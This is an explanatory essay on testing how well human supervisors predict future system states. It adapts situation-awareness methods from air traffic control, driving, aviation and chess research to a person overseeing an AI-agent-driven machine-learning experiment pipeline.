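# Measuring projection by asking supervisors to predict system states and experiment results

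## What projection is and how questions can test it

Projection is the ability to predict what a system or situation will do next. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where projection is one part of situation awareness, along with perceiving a changing situation and understanding what it means. Researchers have tested projection in pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear power plant operators, often by asking them questions during a simulated task and comparing their answers with the facts. Researchers can ask the same kind of questions of anyone who supervises an automated system.

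A researcher might supervise an automated research pipeline in which AI agents propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. These agents are programs built on language models that can carry out long tasks with tools. The researcher watches and can step in. A colleague might ask her three questions: which runs are active, why the loss of run 7 is rising, and what run 7 will score when it finishes. The first question tests perception, because she can answer it from a list on her screen, provided she has looked at it. The second tests comprehension, because she has to connect several things she has seen to find a cause. The third tests projection, because she has to predict a result that does not exist yet.

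### Runs, losses, scores and seeds

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the process that adjusts them. The training program feeds the model a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, changes the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the outputs less wrong, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change, is one of the settings that a researcher or an agent chooses before the run.

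Loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are. A language model learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right word gives a loss of 0.69 on that word, and 0.25 gives 1.39. Loss normally falls during a training run, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a sustained rise needs an explanation. The learning rate may be too high, so that each adjustment overshoots, or a damaged file may have got into the data. The rise may also be harmless, if the run has moved on to harder texts as planned.

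A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and use those to compute a validation score, such as the percentage of unseen problems the model solves. The colleague's third question was about this score.

A training run has two random parts, the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. If the supervisor repeats a run and changes only the seed, the score may be 61.4 per cent the first time and 62.1 per cent the second.

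In this setting, an experiment tests a change against a reference run. The agents alter one thing, such as the learning rate, and keep everything else the same. The result is the difference between the two runs' validation scores. If the altered run scores 62.3 and the reference run scores 61.6, the difference is 0.7 points. In this example, changing only the random seed produced a difference as large.

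### The three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an industrial engineer, set out the three levels of situation awareness in the late 1980s. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, call her model arguably the most frequently used. She repeats her definition in a chapter of Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. Level 1 is perceiving the things that matter in one's surroundings, within certain bounds of space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", in which the operator combines separate pieces of information and works out what they mean for her goals. Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

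For air traffic control, Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, sorted what a controller needs to know into these levels. Level 1 includes each aircraft's altitude, heading and speed. Level 2 includes the current distance between two aircraft and how far an aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude. Level 3 includes the aircraft's future routes, the distances that will then separate them, and coming changes in the weather. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is not sharp. Endsley and Rodgers put the projected time an aircraft will spend in the controller's airspace in level 2 (comprehension), although it is about the future.

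Projection also comes in more than one form. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, describes projection as a prediction of how the situation will evolve if nobody acts. Endsley and Rodgers's list has one entry for an aircraft's route under its current instructions and another for its route under instructions that the controller has not yet given. The supervisor needs both kinds of projection, because she has to predict how run 7 will end if she leaves it alone and how it would end if she halved the learning rate now.

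### How projection depends on the other two levels

Mistakes at the lower levels cause mistakes at the higher ones. IEEE gives the example of an operator who misperceives a sensor reading, so misunderstands the situation and predicts it wrongly. With run 7, a supervisor is more likely to mistake the cause of the trouble than to misread the loss curve, and if she does, she will probably forecast the wrong outcome. If the learning rate is too high, the run may never recover. If the trouble is one damaged file, the loss may come down again once the run is past it. If the texts have become harder, the final score may turn out better than the loss curve suggests.

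A person can understand a system's current state and still be unable to predict what it will do next. Endsley explains this with mental models. She argues in Garland and Endsley that, with experience, operators build an internal model of their system in long-term memory. The model directs their attention, lets them combine information without overloading working memory (what a person can keep in mind at once), and generates expectations about what the system will do. People without such a model have to reason forward from the separate facts, which soon fills their working memory. A newcomer to the pipeline might read every curve correctly, know that the learning rate is too high, and still have no idea whether runs of this size recover from it.

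Endsley's taxonomy of errors has a separate category for failures of projection, the third level of situation awareness. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, an analysis of 200 cases from an incident-reporting system, reproduces the taxonomy, which lists two errors at this level, a missing or incomplete mental model and the over-projection of current trends. The supervisor would make the second error if she saw the loss climb for an hour, assumed it would keep climbing until the end of the run, and judged the run a failure, when the rise was only a temporary spike.

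Uncertainty also limits what anyone could foresee. Charles Billings, in his commentary in Garland and Endsley, discusses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer would have after taking in all the available information. It can fall short of the ideal because the situation is too indeterminate or because nobody fully understands the system. The final score of run 7 depends partly on chance, so even a perfect observer of the dashboard could not predict it exactly.

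### From the operator's goals to the questions

Endsley regards a supervisor's performance as an indirect sign of awareness, because other factors also affect performance. She cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6 per cent of cases involved poor decisions by crews whose situation awareness appeared adequate. Poor awareness also doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. For example, a fighter pilot who has lost track of an opponent may come to no harm if the opponent has lost track of him. Asking supervisors direct questions avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what to ask.

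That decision starts with a goal-directed task analysis. The analyst interviews experienced operators and breaks the job into goals, the goals into subgoals, and each subgoal into the decisions it requires. For every decision, the analyst then lists what the operator needs to perceive, comprehend and project.

Endsley and Rodgers did this with eight controllers who were working as instructors. Each watched a re-creation of one or two real incidents to prompt their memory, talked through one or more major tasks for an hour and a half, and returned for a second session to correct the resulting breakdown. The analysts checked the breakdowns against seven videotaped simulations and sent the full draft to all eight controllers for review. They left out fixed knowledge such as rules and procedures, and recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, whether or not current equipment could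 supply it.

In one branch of their hierarchy, the goal is to avoid conflicts between aircraft, and a subgoal is to assess how far apart the aircraft are. Under that subgoal, the controller decides whether the vertical separation between two aircraft meets the limit. To decide, the controller needs to know each aircraft's present altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb or descent (level 1), the vertical distance between them now (level 2), and what that distance will be further along their routes (level 3). Each item can become a test question with little rewording.

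The same analysis for the pipeline might start from the goal of using computing time only on runs that can still answer a question. A subgoal is to decide which runs to stop, and one decision is whether run 7 can still beat its reference. To make that decision, the supervisor needs to know the current loss and the time remaining, the cause of the rise in loss, and the final score with and without her intervention. Asking a colleague for a few interesting questions would be quicker, but those questions might not cover what the job requires.

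### SAGAT: freeze the task and hide the displays

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) requires a task that the experimenter can stop, usually a simulation. Under her instructions in Garland and Endsley, the experimenter first explains every question and takes the subject through practice stops, usually three to five. During the test, the subject should attend to the task as usual and treat the questions as secondary.

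At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays. The subject answers from memory, without talking to anyone. The experimenter encourages guesses because operators also rely on uncertain knowledge when they make decisions. After a fixed time, such as two minutes, the simulation resumes whether or not the subject has finished. The experimenter waits at least three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that the subject has time to understand the situation, and leaves at least a minute between freezes.

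Endsley randomises the questions as well as the timing of the freezes, because subjects can learn to anticipate both. They will prepare for certain events if they notice that freezes accompany them. If they notice that every question concerns, say, the new weather display, they will watch it at the expense of other things, and this shift in attention will look like better awareness. Each stop therefore draws its questions from the full battery, across all three levels, even if the experimenter cares about only one part of it.

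The simulator's computer saves the true state of the simulation at the moment of the freeze, and the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong within a tolerance. An estimate of an aircraft's ground speed, for example, might count as right if it is within 10 miles per hour of the true value. A question that the subject saw but did not answer counts as wrong. The score for each question is the share of correct answers, and Endsley has found that 30 to 60 samples of each question are adequate for each design being compared. Some answers at the higher levels are not in the computer, so an expert observer with access to all the information supplies them. Questions about the future are hard to write partly because there may be no true value to save at the moment of the freeze.

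### SPAM: leave the displays on and time the answer

Francis Durso and his colleagues doubted that memory was the right thing to test. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) point out that a controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to find it. Their Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) therefore leaves all the normal information in view and uses response time as the main measure.

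In their 1999 experiment, twelve instructors controlled simulated traffic. When a question was due, the telephone at the instructor's position rang. The instructors knew that some calls would come from a "center" asking about the situation. Once the instructor picked up, the experimenter read out the question and started a timer, then stopped it at the reply and noted the answer. Green and colleagues describe the same general method, in which the operator learns that a question is waiting, accepts it when the workload allows, and gets a score based on the time taken to answer correctly.

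A quick correct answer means that the operator already knew it or knew exactly where to look. The answer to a question about the future may not be on any display. The response time then includes any reasoning the operator still has to do, so an operator who had already thought ahead would answer faster than one who started thinking when asked.

Durso and colleagues also ran a version of SAGAT with the same instructors. In that condition a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the instructor turned away from the radar display, read the question on the laptop and pressed a key. Each scenario had six questions, each with two possible answers, and an expert helped to choose the moments for them, so the freezes were not random as Endsley recommends. Three questions concerned the present, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" The other three concerned the future: "Will DAL423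 and FDX279 be traffic for each other, yes or no?" (Aircraft are traffic for each other when the controller has to watch for a conflict between them.)

The supervisor could take either test. In a SAGAT version, the dashboard would go blank and she would write down from memory the score she expected for run 7. In a SPAM version, she would receive a message while she worked and could consult every curve before replying, but her reply would be timed.

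### Prediction and understanding

Suppose that two supervisors each forecast a score of 62 per cent for run 7, and it finishes at 62. One had worked out that the run had moved on to harder texts, and she knew how such runs usually end. The other had noticed that the last five runs all finished near 62. Both get the same mark. On Endsley's account, people use a mental model of the system to make projections, so a correct forecast might be taken as evidence of a good model. How useful a test of projection is for people who supervise automated research depends on whether a tester can justifiably draw that inference.

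## Why questions about the future are hard to write

When a tester asks a question about the future, the answer usually doesn't exist yet. Until it does, the supervisor keeps working, chance affects the result, and people may find they disagree about what the question meant. Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001), in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, listed dozens of things an infantry platoon leader needs to project, such as enemy casualties and the time it will take to reach cover. They wrote 21 questions and put 13 of them to officers in a simulated town, but only two of those 13 were about the future.

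### When the supervisor changes the outcome

Suppose a tester asks an air traffic controller, "Will these two aircraft come too close to each other in the next ten minutes?" The controller sees that they will, answers yes, and turns one of them away. The aircraft pass at a safe distance, so the tester marks her answer wrong. Another controller overlooks the conflict and answers no. He notices the danger five minutes later, just in time to prevent it, and the tester marks his answer correct.

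A controller's job is to prevent such predictions from coming true. A controller who sees an alert about a predicted conflict must evaluate it and "take appropriate action as early as practical", under the rules in *Section 1. ERAM*, which cover the automation that American en route controllers use. Green and colleagues describe the general pattern as a feedback loop, in which projection leads to a decision and an action, and the action changes the environment that the operator was projecting.

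The usual fix is to add a condition: "If nobody gives either aircraft a new instruction, will they come too close?" The first controller can now correctly answer yes. But she will still turn the aircraft, so the record won't show whether they would have come too close. The tester has to rely on an expert observer's judgement instead, as SAGAT does for some of its questions.

In a research pipeline, the supervisor can stop a run before it produces the result she was asked to predict. If she expects run 7 to fail, she stops it, and it never gets a final score. A tester who drops stopped runs from the analysis will score only the forecasts that were hopeful enough for her to let the run continue. The test will then not detect a habit of giving up on good runs too early.

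A tester can also ask about events that the supervisor has little power over. Strater and colleagues scripted their missions so that, for example, a sniper fired from the same building for every officer. In a pipeline, the tester could ask the supervisor about runs that belong to another team. Her actions would then be unlikely to change the outcomes, but the questions would leave out part of her job, which is to foresee the effects of her own decisions.

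### How far ahead to ask

An ordinary training run might have 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the model's numbers once. The loss might be 6.0 after 200 steps, 3.55 after 2,000, 3.40 after 3,000 and 3.05 after 9,900, and end at 3.04. The tester asks, "What will the loss be at the end of the run?"

If the tester asks at step 9,900, the supervisor can answer with the current loss and be wrong by only 0.01, so the question tests perception even though it is about the future. At step 200, the loss is still falling fast, and a run that will end at 2.9 may look almost the same as one that will end at 3.3. A supervisor can make a sensible guess if she remembers how similar runs ended, but seeing the current curve helps her very little. If two equally experienced supervisors give different answers, the one who is closer will mostly have been lucky.

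Step 3,000 is the best of the three moments to ask, because simple rules no longer work. Repeating the current loss gives 3.40, which is 0.36 too high. Extending the last 1,000 steps in a straight line gives 2.35, which is 0.69 too low. To do better, the supervisor has to know how quickly such curves flatten and whether the agents have scheduled a cut in the learning rate towards the end, which often lowers the loss further.

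The best time to ask a question depends on the outcome it asks about. As a rough limit, a question comes too early if someone who had perfectly observed all the available information could answer it no better than someone who had seen none of it. In the terms that Billings discusses in Garland and Endsley, such a question requires awareness that was not attainable.

### Driving tests that stop the film

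Driving researchers have measured how accuracy falls as people have to predict from earlier evidence. They show a film shot from a moving car, cut to a black screen as a hazard is about to develop, and ask, "What happens next?" In older hazard tests, people press a button as soon as they see a danger. The examiner can't be sure what they were reacting to, and a skilled driver who sees a hazard but feels able to deal with it may press late or not at all. Asking for a prediction avoids both problems.

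In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall tested 42 drivers, all university students. Half were novices, who had held a full licence for 1.8 years on average, and the other half averaged 6.4 years. Each driver watched 40 clips lasting 15 to 30 seconds. Thirty clips led up to a hazard, and the other ten were included to discourage guessing.

Crundall made three versions of each hazard clip, each stopping at a different point. In one example, the late version stopped just before a pedestrian stepped into the road, the middle version stopped while she was moving towards the edge of the pavement, and the early version stopped when her head first came into view. On average, the middle stop came about 0.8 seconds before the late one, and the early stop about 1.25 seconds before it. Each driver saw ten early, ten middle and ten late clips, and Crundall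 varied which version of a clip each driver saw so that differences between the clips would not distort the comparison. After each clip, the driver named the source of the hazard, said where it was, and predicted what would happen. Each answer earned up to two points.

The drivers earned 88.1 per cent of the points at the late stop, 79.1 per cent at the middle stop and 56.9 per cent at the early one. Experienced drivers scored 79.9 per cent overall and novices 69.5 per cent. The gap between the groups did not change reliably with the stopping point, so stopping earlier made the test harder but no better at distinguishing experienced drivers from novices.

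Ventsislavova and Crundall, in *The hazard prediction test*, repeated the comparison with 61 drivers and 15 new clips. Their earliest stop came 1.2 seconds before their latest, almost the same interval as before, but drivers correctly predicted only 28.6 per cent of hazards at the earliest stop, 50.7 per cent at the middle stop and 72.3 per cent at the latest. Ventsislavova and Crundall think the warning signs appeared later in the new clips. Stricter marking may explain part of the difference, because they gave one point or none where Crundall had given partial credit. Even so, a tester should choose the horizon by what evidence is visible as well as by time. For example, if a damaged file enters the data at step 6,000 and nobody knows about it beforehand, a supervisor at step 5,000 cannot foresee the trouble.

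When a driving video stops for a prediction question, the screen has to go black. Crundall cites earlier studies in which experienced drivers did better than novices when the picture disappeared but not when it froze on the last frame. A frozen picture gives a novice time to look for the clue that an experienced driver has already noticed. The same could happen if a supervisor could study a loss curve for as long as she liked before answering. Timing the answer, as SPAM does, would at least show the delay.

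### Questions that give away what matters

In one question, Durso and colleagues asked controllers whether flights DAL423 and FDX279 would be traffic for each other. Two of the three scenarios with such questions had 20 aircraft each, or 190 possible pairs. A controller who hears the question knows which pair to examine, so she may answer correctly without having noticed either aircraft beforehand. On a timed test, though, she would probably take longer.

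An open question fixes this by making the controller find the pair herself: "Which aircraft, if any, will be traffic for each other in the next ten minutes?" But the answers are harder to mark, because she may name one correct pair and miss another, or add a pair that never comes close.

Strater and colleagues avoided this problem by having the officer first place all the friendly and enemy forces he knew of on a map at every halt. Later questions, such as "Which enemy element is your highest level threat?", used his marks as the possible answers, so an officer who had missed an enemy position could not learn of it from the list. A supervisor could similarly write down which runs she thinks are in trouble, then forecast the result of each.

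The timing of a question can also hint at the answer. If the film always stops just before a hazard, the driver knows that one is coming and only has to decide which. Crundall included ten uneventful clips partly for this reason. In *An online hazard prediction test*, drivers first said whether the clip had contained a hazard, and then chose one of four continuations. Experienced drivers did better than novices on the second question, provided they had recognised the hazard in the first. Similarly, if a tester messages the supervisor only when a loss curve turns upwards, the message itself reveals the upturn.

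### Events that hardly ever happen

The events a supervisor most needs to foresee may be so rare that an ordinary day's questions never include one. Suppose two runs in every hundred diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and never comes back down. A supervisor who always answers no to "Will this run diverge?" will be right 98 per cent of the time. If the tester asks about 50 runs, probably at most one will diverge, and a supervisor who correctly predicts that divergence may have been lucky.

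Testers can create the events they need. For a separate part of their experiment, Durso and colleagues planted five errors in each of two half-hour scenarios. For example, one pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly and another did not follow one. The researchers kept the errors at least a minute apart and out of the first and last two minutes, but still had to exclude one error per scenario from the scoring because of timing problems. They measured how quickly the instructors noticed and corrected each error. This tests detection, but a tester could plant errors in the same way and ask what they will lead to. *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions* uses computer animation, so its developers did not have to film traffic until ten suitable hazards occurred.

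But planting events makes them common. Three-quarters of Crundall's 40 half-minute clips contained a hazard, far more than a driver would meet in 20 minutes on real roads. People look for trouble when they expect it, so a good score on such a test doesn't show how often the same person would foresee trouble when it is rare. For the pipeline, a tester could mix a few sabotaged runs with many normal ones and report the results for each kind separately. Alternatively, the tester could ask about something that varies in every run, such as how far the loss will move in the next 500 steps.

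### Reciting the plan

A pilot who knows the flight plan can say where the aircraft will be in ten minutes without thinking about the traffic, the wind or anything else that might interfere. In *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, Strybel, Vu and colleagues tested 13 pilots on a simulated approach to Dallas–Fort Worth airport. The pilots answered 47 per cent of questions about the future correctly with the displays visible, and 29 per cent with them hidden. Strybel and colleagues think this is probably because the displays showed the flight plan.

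The study's other results support this explanation. When the pilots could see the displays, their score on questions that asked for a fact doubled from 33 to 66 per cent, but they did no better on questions that required them to work something out (31 per cent with the displays hidden, 26 per cent with them visible). The comparison isn't perfect, because the pilots answered eight questions at a time when the displays were off and one at a time when they were on. Still, it suggests that the answers to some of the questions about the future were easy to look up.

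"Which experiment will the agents start after run 7?" doesn't test projection if the dashboard shows a queue, because the supervisor can read the answer there. A better question is "Which experiments in the queue will the agents cancel or change once they have the result of run 7?" To answer that, she has to predict both the result and how the agents will react to it. The tester can check each question by asking a colleague who hasn't followed the work and can see only the queue. If the colleague gets the answer right, the question probably doesn't test projection.

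Automated forecasts cause a similar problem. The system that American en route controllers use predicts each aircraft's path and warns of conflicts. A controller who says that two aircraft will conflict may have foreseen the conflict or read the warning.

### Wording that people can dispute

Strater and colleagues required every question to have a right or wrong answer. One question was "What do you expect the enemy to do in the next five minutes?", and the officer could choose from attack, nothing, move positions, defend, retreat and other. But an enemy squad might move to a new building in the second minute and open fire from it in the fourth, which would make both "move positions" and "attack" defensible. Asking for the enemy's first action, or letting the officer choose more than one answer, would remove the ambiguity.

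Free answers leave the same work to the markers. Ventsislavova and Crundall asked drivers to name the hazard, say where it was and describe how the situation would develop. Two people marked each answer independently. Their agreement was good, between 0.80 and 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. But the markers knew what had happened in each clip and only had to decide whether a short sentence described it.

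"Will the new learning rate help?" is too vague to score, because "help" could mean any improvement in the loss or the validation score, at any time and compared with any other run. A usable version names the measure, the comparison, the deadline and the smallest difference that counts: "At step 10,000, will run 7's validation score in the log be at least one percentage point above that of its reference run?" The tester should also decide beforehand how to score the question if the run crashes or the log is incomplete, because once the result is in, each person will be tempted to choose the reading that suits them.

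### Choosing a format

The same run can supply questions in several formats.

| Format | Question about run 7 |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will its final validation score be higher than its reference run's? |
| Time to an event | How many more steps will it take for the loss to fall below 3.2? |
| Numerical value | What will its validation score be at step 10,000? |
| Next action | What will the agents do first about the rising loss? |
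| Conditional | If you halved the learning rate now, what would the score be at step 10,000? |

Yes-or-no questions are easy to mark and quick to answer, which suits supervisors busy with something else. But they can also guess the right answers. One of Durso and colleagues' scenarios had three questions about the future, and a person who tossed a coin for each would get all three right one time in eight. A tester therefore needs many such questions to learn much about one person.

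A numerical forecast contains more information than a prediction of which run will win. If the supervisor expects 62.3 per cent for run 7 and 61.6 for its reference, the tester knows that she expects run 7 to win and can later see how far off her scores were. But people do not always think in exact numbers. Strybel and colleagues note that SPAM questions tend to be relative ("Which aircraft is higher?") because this is thought to fit how controllers picture traffic. A supervisor choosing between two runs may likewise have a firm view about which will win but only a vague idea of either score. The relative question is then closer to her decision, unless the runs are so evenly matched that the random seed decides the winner.

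Questions about when something will happen are natural where the supervisor has to act before a deadline. Strater and colleagues, for example, list the projected time to the objective among the things a platoon leader needs to know. These questions are hard to write because the event may never happen. Run 7's loss may never fall below 3.2, so "not before the run ends" has to be an acceptable answer.

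A question about what an enemy or agent will do next is easier to mark if it offers a list of options, but the wrong options have to be believable. Ventsislavova and Crundall took their wrong options from the most common wrong answers drivers had given to a free-answer version of the test. They gave the new version to 51 other drivers, and scores rose with experience, from 71.7 per cent for learners to 89.5 per cent for drivers with more than six years' experience. When they matched 20 drivers from each version by experience, scores were slightly higher with options, but the difference could have been due to chance, and both versions separated novices from experienced drivers. A tester could collect wrong answers about the pipeline in the same way. The question should be about what the agents will do, because asking the supervisor what she will do herself tests her intentions.

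Conditional questions come closest to the supervisor's real decisions, since she is choosing between possible futures, but they are also the hardest to check. If she halves the learning rate, she will see what happens but not what would have happened if she had left the run alone. Unlike with air traffic, the tester can save a copy of a training run and continue it both ways, though this takes extra computing time.

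### Rewriting a question about run 7

Suppose run 7 is at step 4,000 of 10,000 and its loss has been rising for an hour. The tester asks the supervisor, "Will run 7 recover?"

The word "recover" could mean that the loss stops rising, that it returns to its earlier level or that the run ends with a good score. The purpose of the run is to compare its final score with the reference run's, so the tester chooses the third meaning and asks, "Will run 7 score at least 62 per cent on the validation problems at step 10,000?"

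The supervisor may stop the run before then, so the question should ask what will happen if no human intervenes. "If nobody acts" would be too broad for an automated pipeline, because it would also exclude actions by the agents. They might restart the run from a saved copy, for example, and the supervisor should be able to predict that. To get an outcome even if the supervisor steps in, the tester can continue a copy of the run with the agents in charge and no human changes.

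The message also tells her that something about run 7 deserves attention. The tester can avoid this by asking at a time fixed in advance and by asking about every active run. Some of these will be ordinary runs, which will show whether she can tell a run in trouble from one that is doing well. Finally, a numerical answer would reveal more than a yes or no. The new version reads:

"Assume that no person changes or stops any of the six active runs from now on, and that the agents continue under their current rules. What validation score, to one decimal place, will the log show for each run at step 10,000? If you expect the agents to stop a run before that step, write 'stopped'."

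The tester can now mark the answers from the logs. But the supervisor could still answer 62 for all six runs because the last five runs finished near 62, so the tester should include some runs that are likely to end well above or below 62.

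## What studies of controllers and pilots found

Questions about the future take more work to write than questions about the present, but they would be worth the extra work if people who answer them well also do the job well. A few researchers have scored the two kinds of question separately and compared the scores with people's skill or performance.

### Controllers with work left over

Durso and colleagues tested whether measures of situation awareness could predict how well their twelve instructors controlled traffic. The instructors had worked in air traffic control for 18.8 years on average. The expert who had helped to write the questions also judged the instructors' performance. He watched them work and counted how many of 27 aspects of the job they did less than satisfactorily. At the end of each half-hour scenario, he also counted the remaining actions, the control actions that flights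 still needed before they could leave the sector. Everyone began a given scenario with the same traffic, so a controller with fewer remaining actions had moved the aircraft along more efficiently.

Instructors who did well on one measure often did no better than others on the second. Across four scenarios, the correlation between the two counts ranged from −0.47 to 0.14. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in perfect step, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.)

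After each scenario, the instructors rated their workload on six scales, including effort and mental demand. Durso and colleagues then tested whether adding awareness scores improved on predictions made from workload alone. They used regression, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that best predicts an outcome.

The clearest result came from the SAGAT condition, in which the instructors answered from memory. Their answers about the future, answers about the present and ratings of effort together accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in remaining actions. Instructors who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left, while those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more.

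The published weights are −0.15 for the future and 0.24 for the present. They make more sense as the change in remaining actions for each percentage point of correct answers, although Durso and colleagues call them β weights, which usually means weights for measures put on a common scale. Weights of that kind would have to be larger, because the share of the variance they explain can't exceed their sum, ignoring signs, and that sum is 0.56 with the weight for effort included. If the weights are per percentage point, one more correct answer out of three about the future went with about 5 fewer remaining actions, and one more about the present went with about 8 more.

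Durso and colleagues also grouped the instructors by score, counting two or three correct answers out of three as good and none or one as poor. Four instructors were good at questions about the present and poor at questions about the future, and they finished with 24 remaining actions on average. Two had the opposite pattern and finished with 8. The other six were good at both or poor at both.

In the SPAM condition, where the displays stayed on, instructors who took longer to answer questions about the future had more actions left to perform. These response times explained only 13 per cent of the variance in actions left, and no score on questions about the present entered the regression equation.

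Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers attend to the present at the expense of the future. A supervisor of a research pipeline could do the same, for example by checking the loss curves often enough to know every current value but not deciding which runs to stop.

But controllers also need to know the present. Those who answered more SAGAT questions about it correctly detected more of the errors that the researchers had planted in a separate team scenario. The expert gave better evaluations to instructors with better answers about the future in the SAGAT condition, but to those with better answers about the present in the SPAM condition.

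### Eight predictors and twelve people

Durso and colleagues used stepwise regression, in which a program chooses the predictors by adding or removing them based on statistical significance. They set the significance threshold at 15 per cent, though researchers more often use 5 per cent. For the SAGAT condition, the program chose from eight candidate predictors (six workload scales and two question scores) using data from only twelve people.

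If all eight candidate predictors were independent and unrelated to the outcome, the chance that at least one would pass a 15 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73 per cent. The real risk was lower because several workload scales measured almost the same thing, and both question scores passed the 5 per cent threshold in the final equation. Still, an equation chosen this way usually fits the people it came from better than it would fit anyone else. The 74 per cent figure is corrected for the three predictors in the equation, but not for the five that the program tried and left out.

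The published results also contain a contradiction. The weight for effort is negative, so instructors who reported more effort should have had fewer actions left, which means better performance. But Durso and colleagues write that less effort went with better performance, so either the sign of the weight or that statement must be a mistake.

The question scores were imprecise. Only three questions asked about the future, each with two choices, so someone who guessed on all of them had a 50% chance of counting as good. The group of two "future-focused" controllers could easily have had different members on another day.

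The scenarios may also have affected the result, because different instructors took the SAGAT test in different scenarios, each with its own questions and either 20 or 26 aircraft. If the scenario that left the most actions remaining also had the easiest questions about the present, good answers about the present would go with more actions remaining even if knowing the present did no harm. Durso and colleagues warn that their results may reflect differences between scenarios as well as between people. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a controller who has fallen behind has to deal with whatever is most urgent and has little time to think ahead.

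Durso and colleagues see support for their explanation in a questionnaire. Instructors who rated their own understanding of the situation higher had more actions left. But *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, concludes that such ratings mainly reflect confidence. Overconfident controllers might finish with more actions left regardless of what they were attending to.

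The link between projection and remaining work is the more believable finding, because it appeared in both the SAGAT and SPAM conditions, which used different scenarios. The idea that knowing the current situation makes a controller less efficient needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

### Chess masters and intermediate players

Durso and several of the same researchers had previously tested chess players. According to Durso and colleagues' summary of that study, questions about the current state of the game separated novices from better players, but it took questions about the future of the game to separate intermediate players from masters.

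This could mean that masters differ from intermediate players mainly in how well they look ahead. It could also mean that the questions about the present were too easy to show a difference between the groups. Either way, asking two experienced supervisors what is on the dashboard would probably do little to help a tester compare them.

Chess also differs from most supervision because both players can see the whole position and no chance is involved, so a strong player can work out much of what is coming. A supervisor often has less information, as the drivers did at Crundall's early stops.

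### Fighter pilots who were too sure

In *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011) had sixteen military fighter pilots fly a simulated air combat mission. They used SAGAT to test all three levels of situation awareness and asked the pilots how confident they were. The pilots were least accurate and most overconfident on the projection questions.

These two results are closely connected. Suppose a pilot feels 80 per cent sure of every answer. If he is right about 75 per cent of present facts and 50 per cent of future ones, his overconfidence rises from 5 points to 30 only because the questions about the future are harder. The pilots studied did not lower their confidence enough to match the drop in their accuracy. For a supervisor, then, feeling sure of a forecast would be a poor reason to act on it without checking.

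The low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the pilots were bad at projection, since even a perfect observer could not have foreseen everything an enemy pilot would do. To separate the pilots' errors from this unavoidable uncertainty, a tester would need to know how accurate a perfect observer's predictions could have been.

Sulistyawati and colleagues also gave the pilots tests of cognitive ability. Projection was strongly associated with mathematical aptitude, which they treat as a measure of reasoning, while perception and comprehension were associated with other abilities. This fits the idea that projection involves more than remembering what was on the display. But two supervisors who know a pipeline equally well might get different scores because one is better at reasoning with numbers. With only sixteen pilots, the strength of the association is uncertain.

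Both projection and overconfidence helped predict how well the pilots survived the mission. This is further evidence that projection matters for performance, from a different job and with a different measure of success. But like the controllers' experiment, it was a small simulation in which the researchers observed who did well and did not try to improve anyone's projection. Pilots who are better in general may both predict better and survive longer.

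### Predicting the average and predicting the spread

A person can correctly predict the most likely result but misjudge how much results vary. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2019) review experiments on this in *Model of variability estimation*, including a series from their own laboratory at Colorado State University. Participants in that series predicted the paths of moving objects, a task similar to forecasting a hurricane's path.

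In one of the experiments, 83 participants saw an object's starting point and a possible position a little later, and clicked where they expected it to end up. The computer then showed them where it actually ended up. In each block of 20 trials, the paths varied randomly around the same average direction and speed, so participants could learn where the paths usually ended and how widely they scattered. In the next 20 trials, participants saw a circle and estimated the probability that the object would finish inside it, without getting feedback.

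The participants learned the average path fairly well, although even in their last five trials they did worse than they would have done by always clicking on the average end point. They were worse at judging the probabilities. For circles near the centre of the scatter, their average estimate was 40 per cent, when the true figure was 32. Those who had predicted the end points more accurately were not reliably better at judging the probabilities. The correlation was 0.07, and with 83 people the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and 0.28, so any relationship is probably weak.

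The researchers then made the paths harder to predict by showing another 59 people objects that turned, changed speed or did both. For circles near the centre, participants gave an average probability of 44 per cent when the true figure was 12 per cent. Again, skill at predicting the end point was not reliably related to skill at judging the spread. The group that saw curved paths at steady speed made the smallest errors in position but overestimated the probabilities most, by 41 percentage points, compared with 21 for the group whose objects both turned and changed speed.

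Overconfidence about the path doesn't fully explain this. Someone who thinks the end points cluster more tightly than they do should overestimate the probability for circles near the centre and underestimate it for circles far away, but the participants overestimated it for both. They may simply have given numbers that were too high. Unfamiliarity with percentages probably doesn't explain the error, because 20 other people made it too when asked how many times out of 100 the object would land in the circle.

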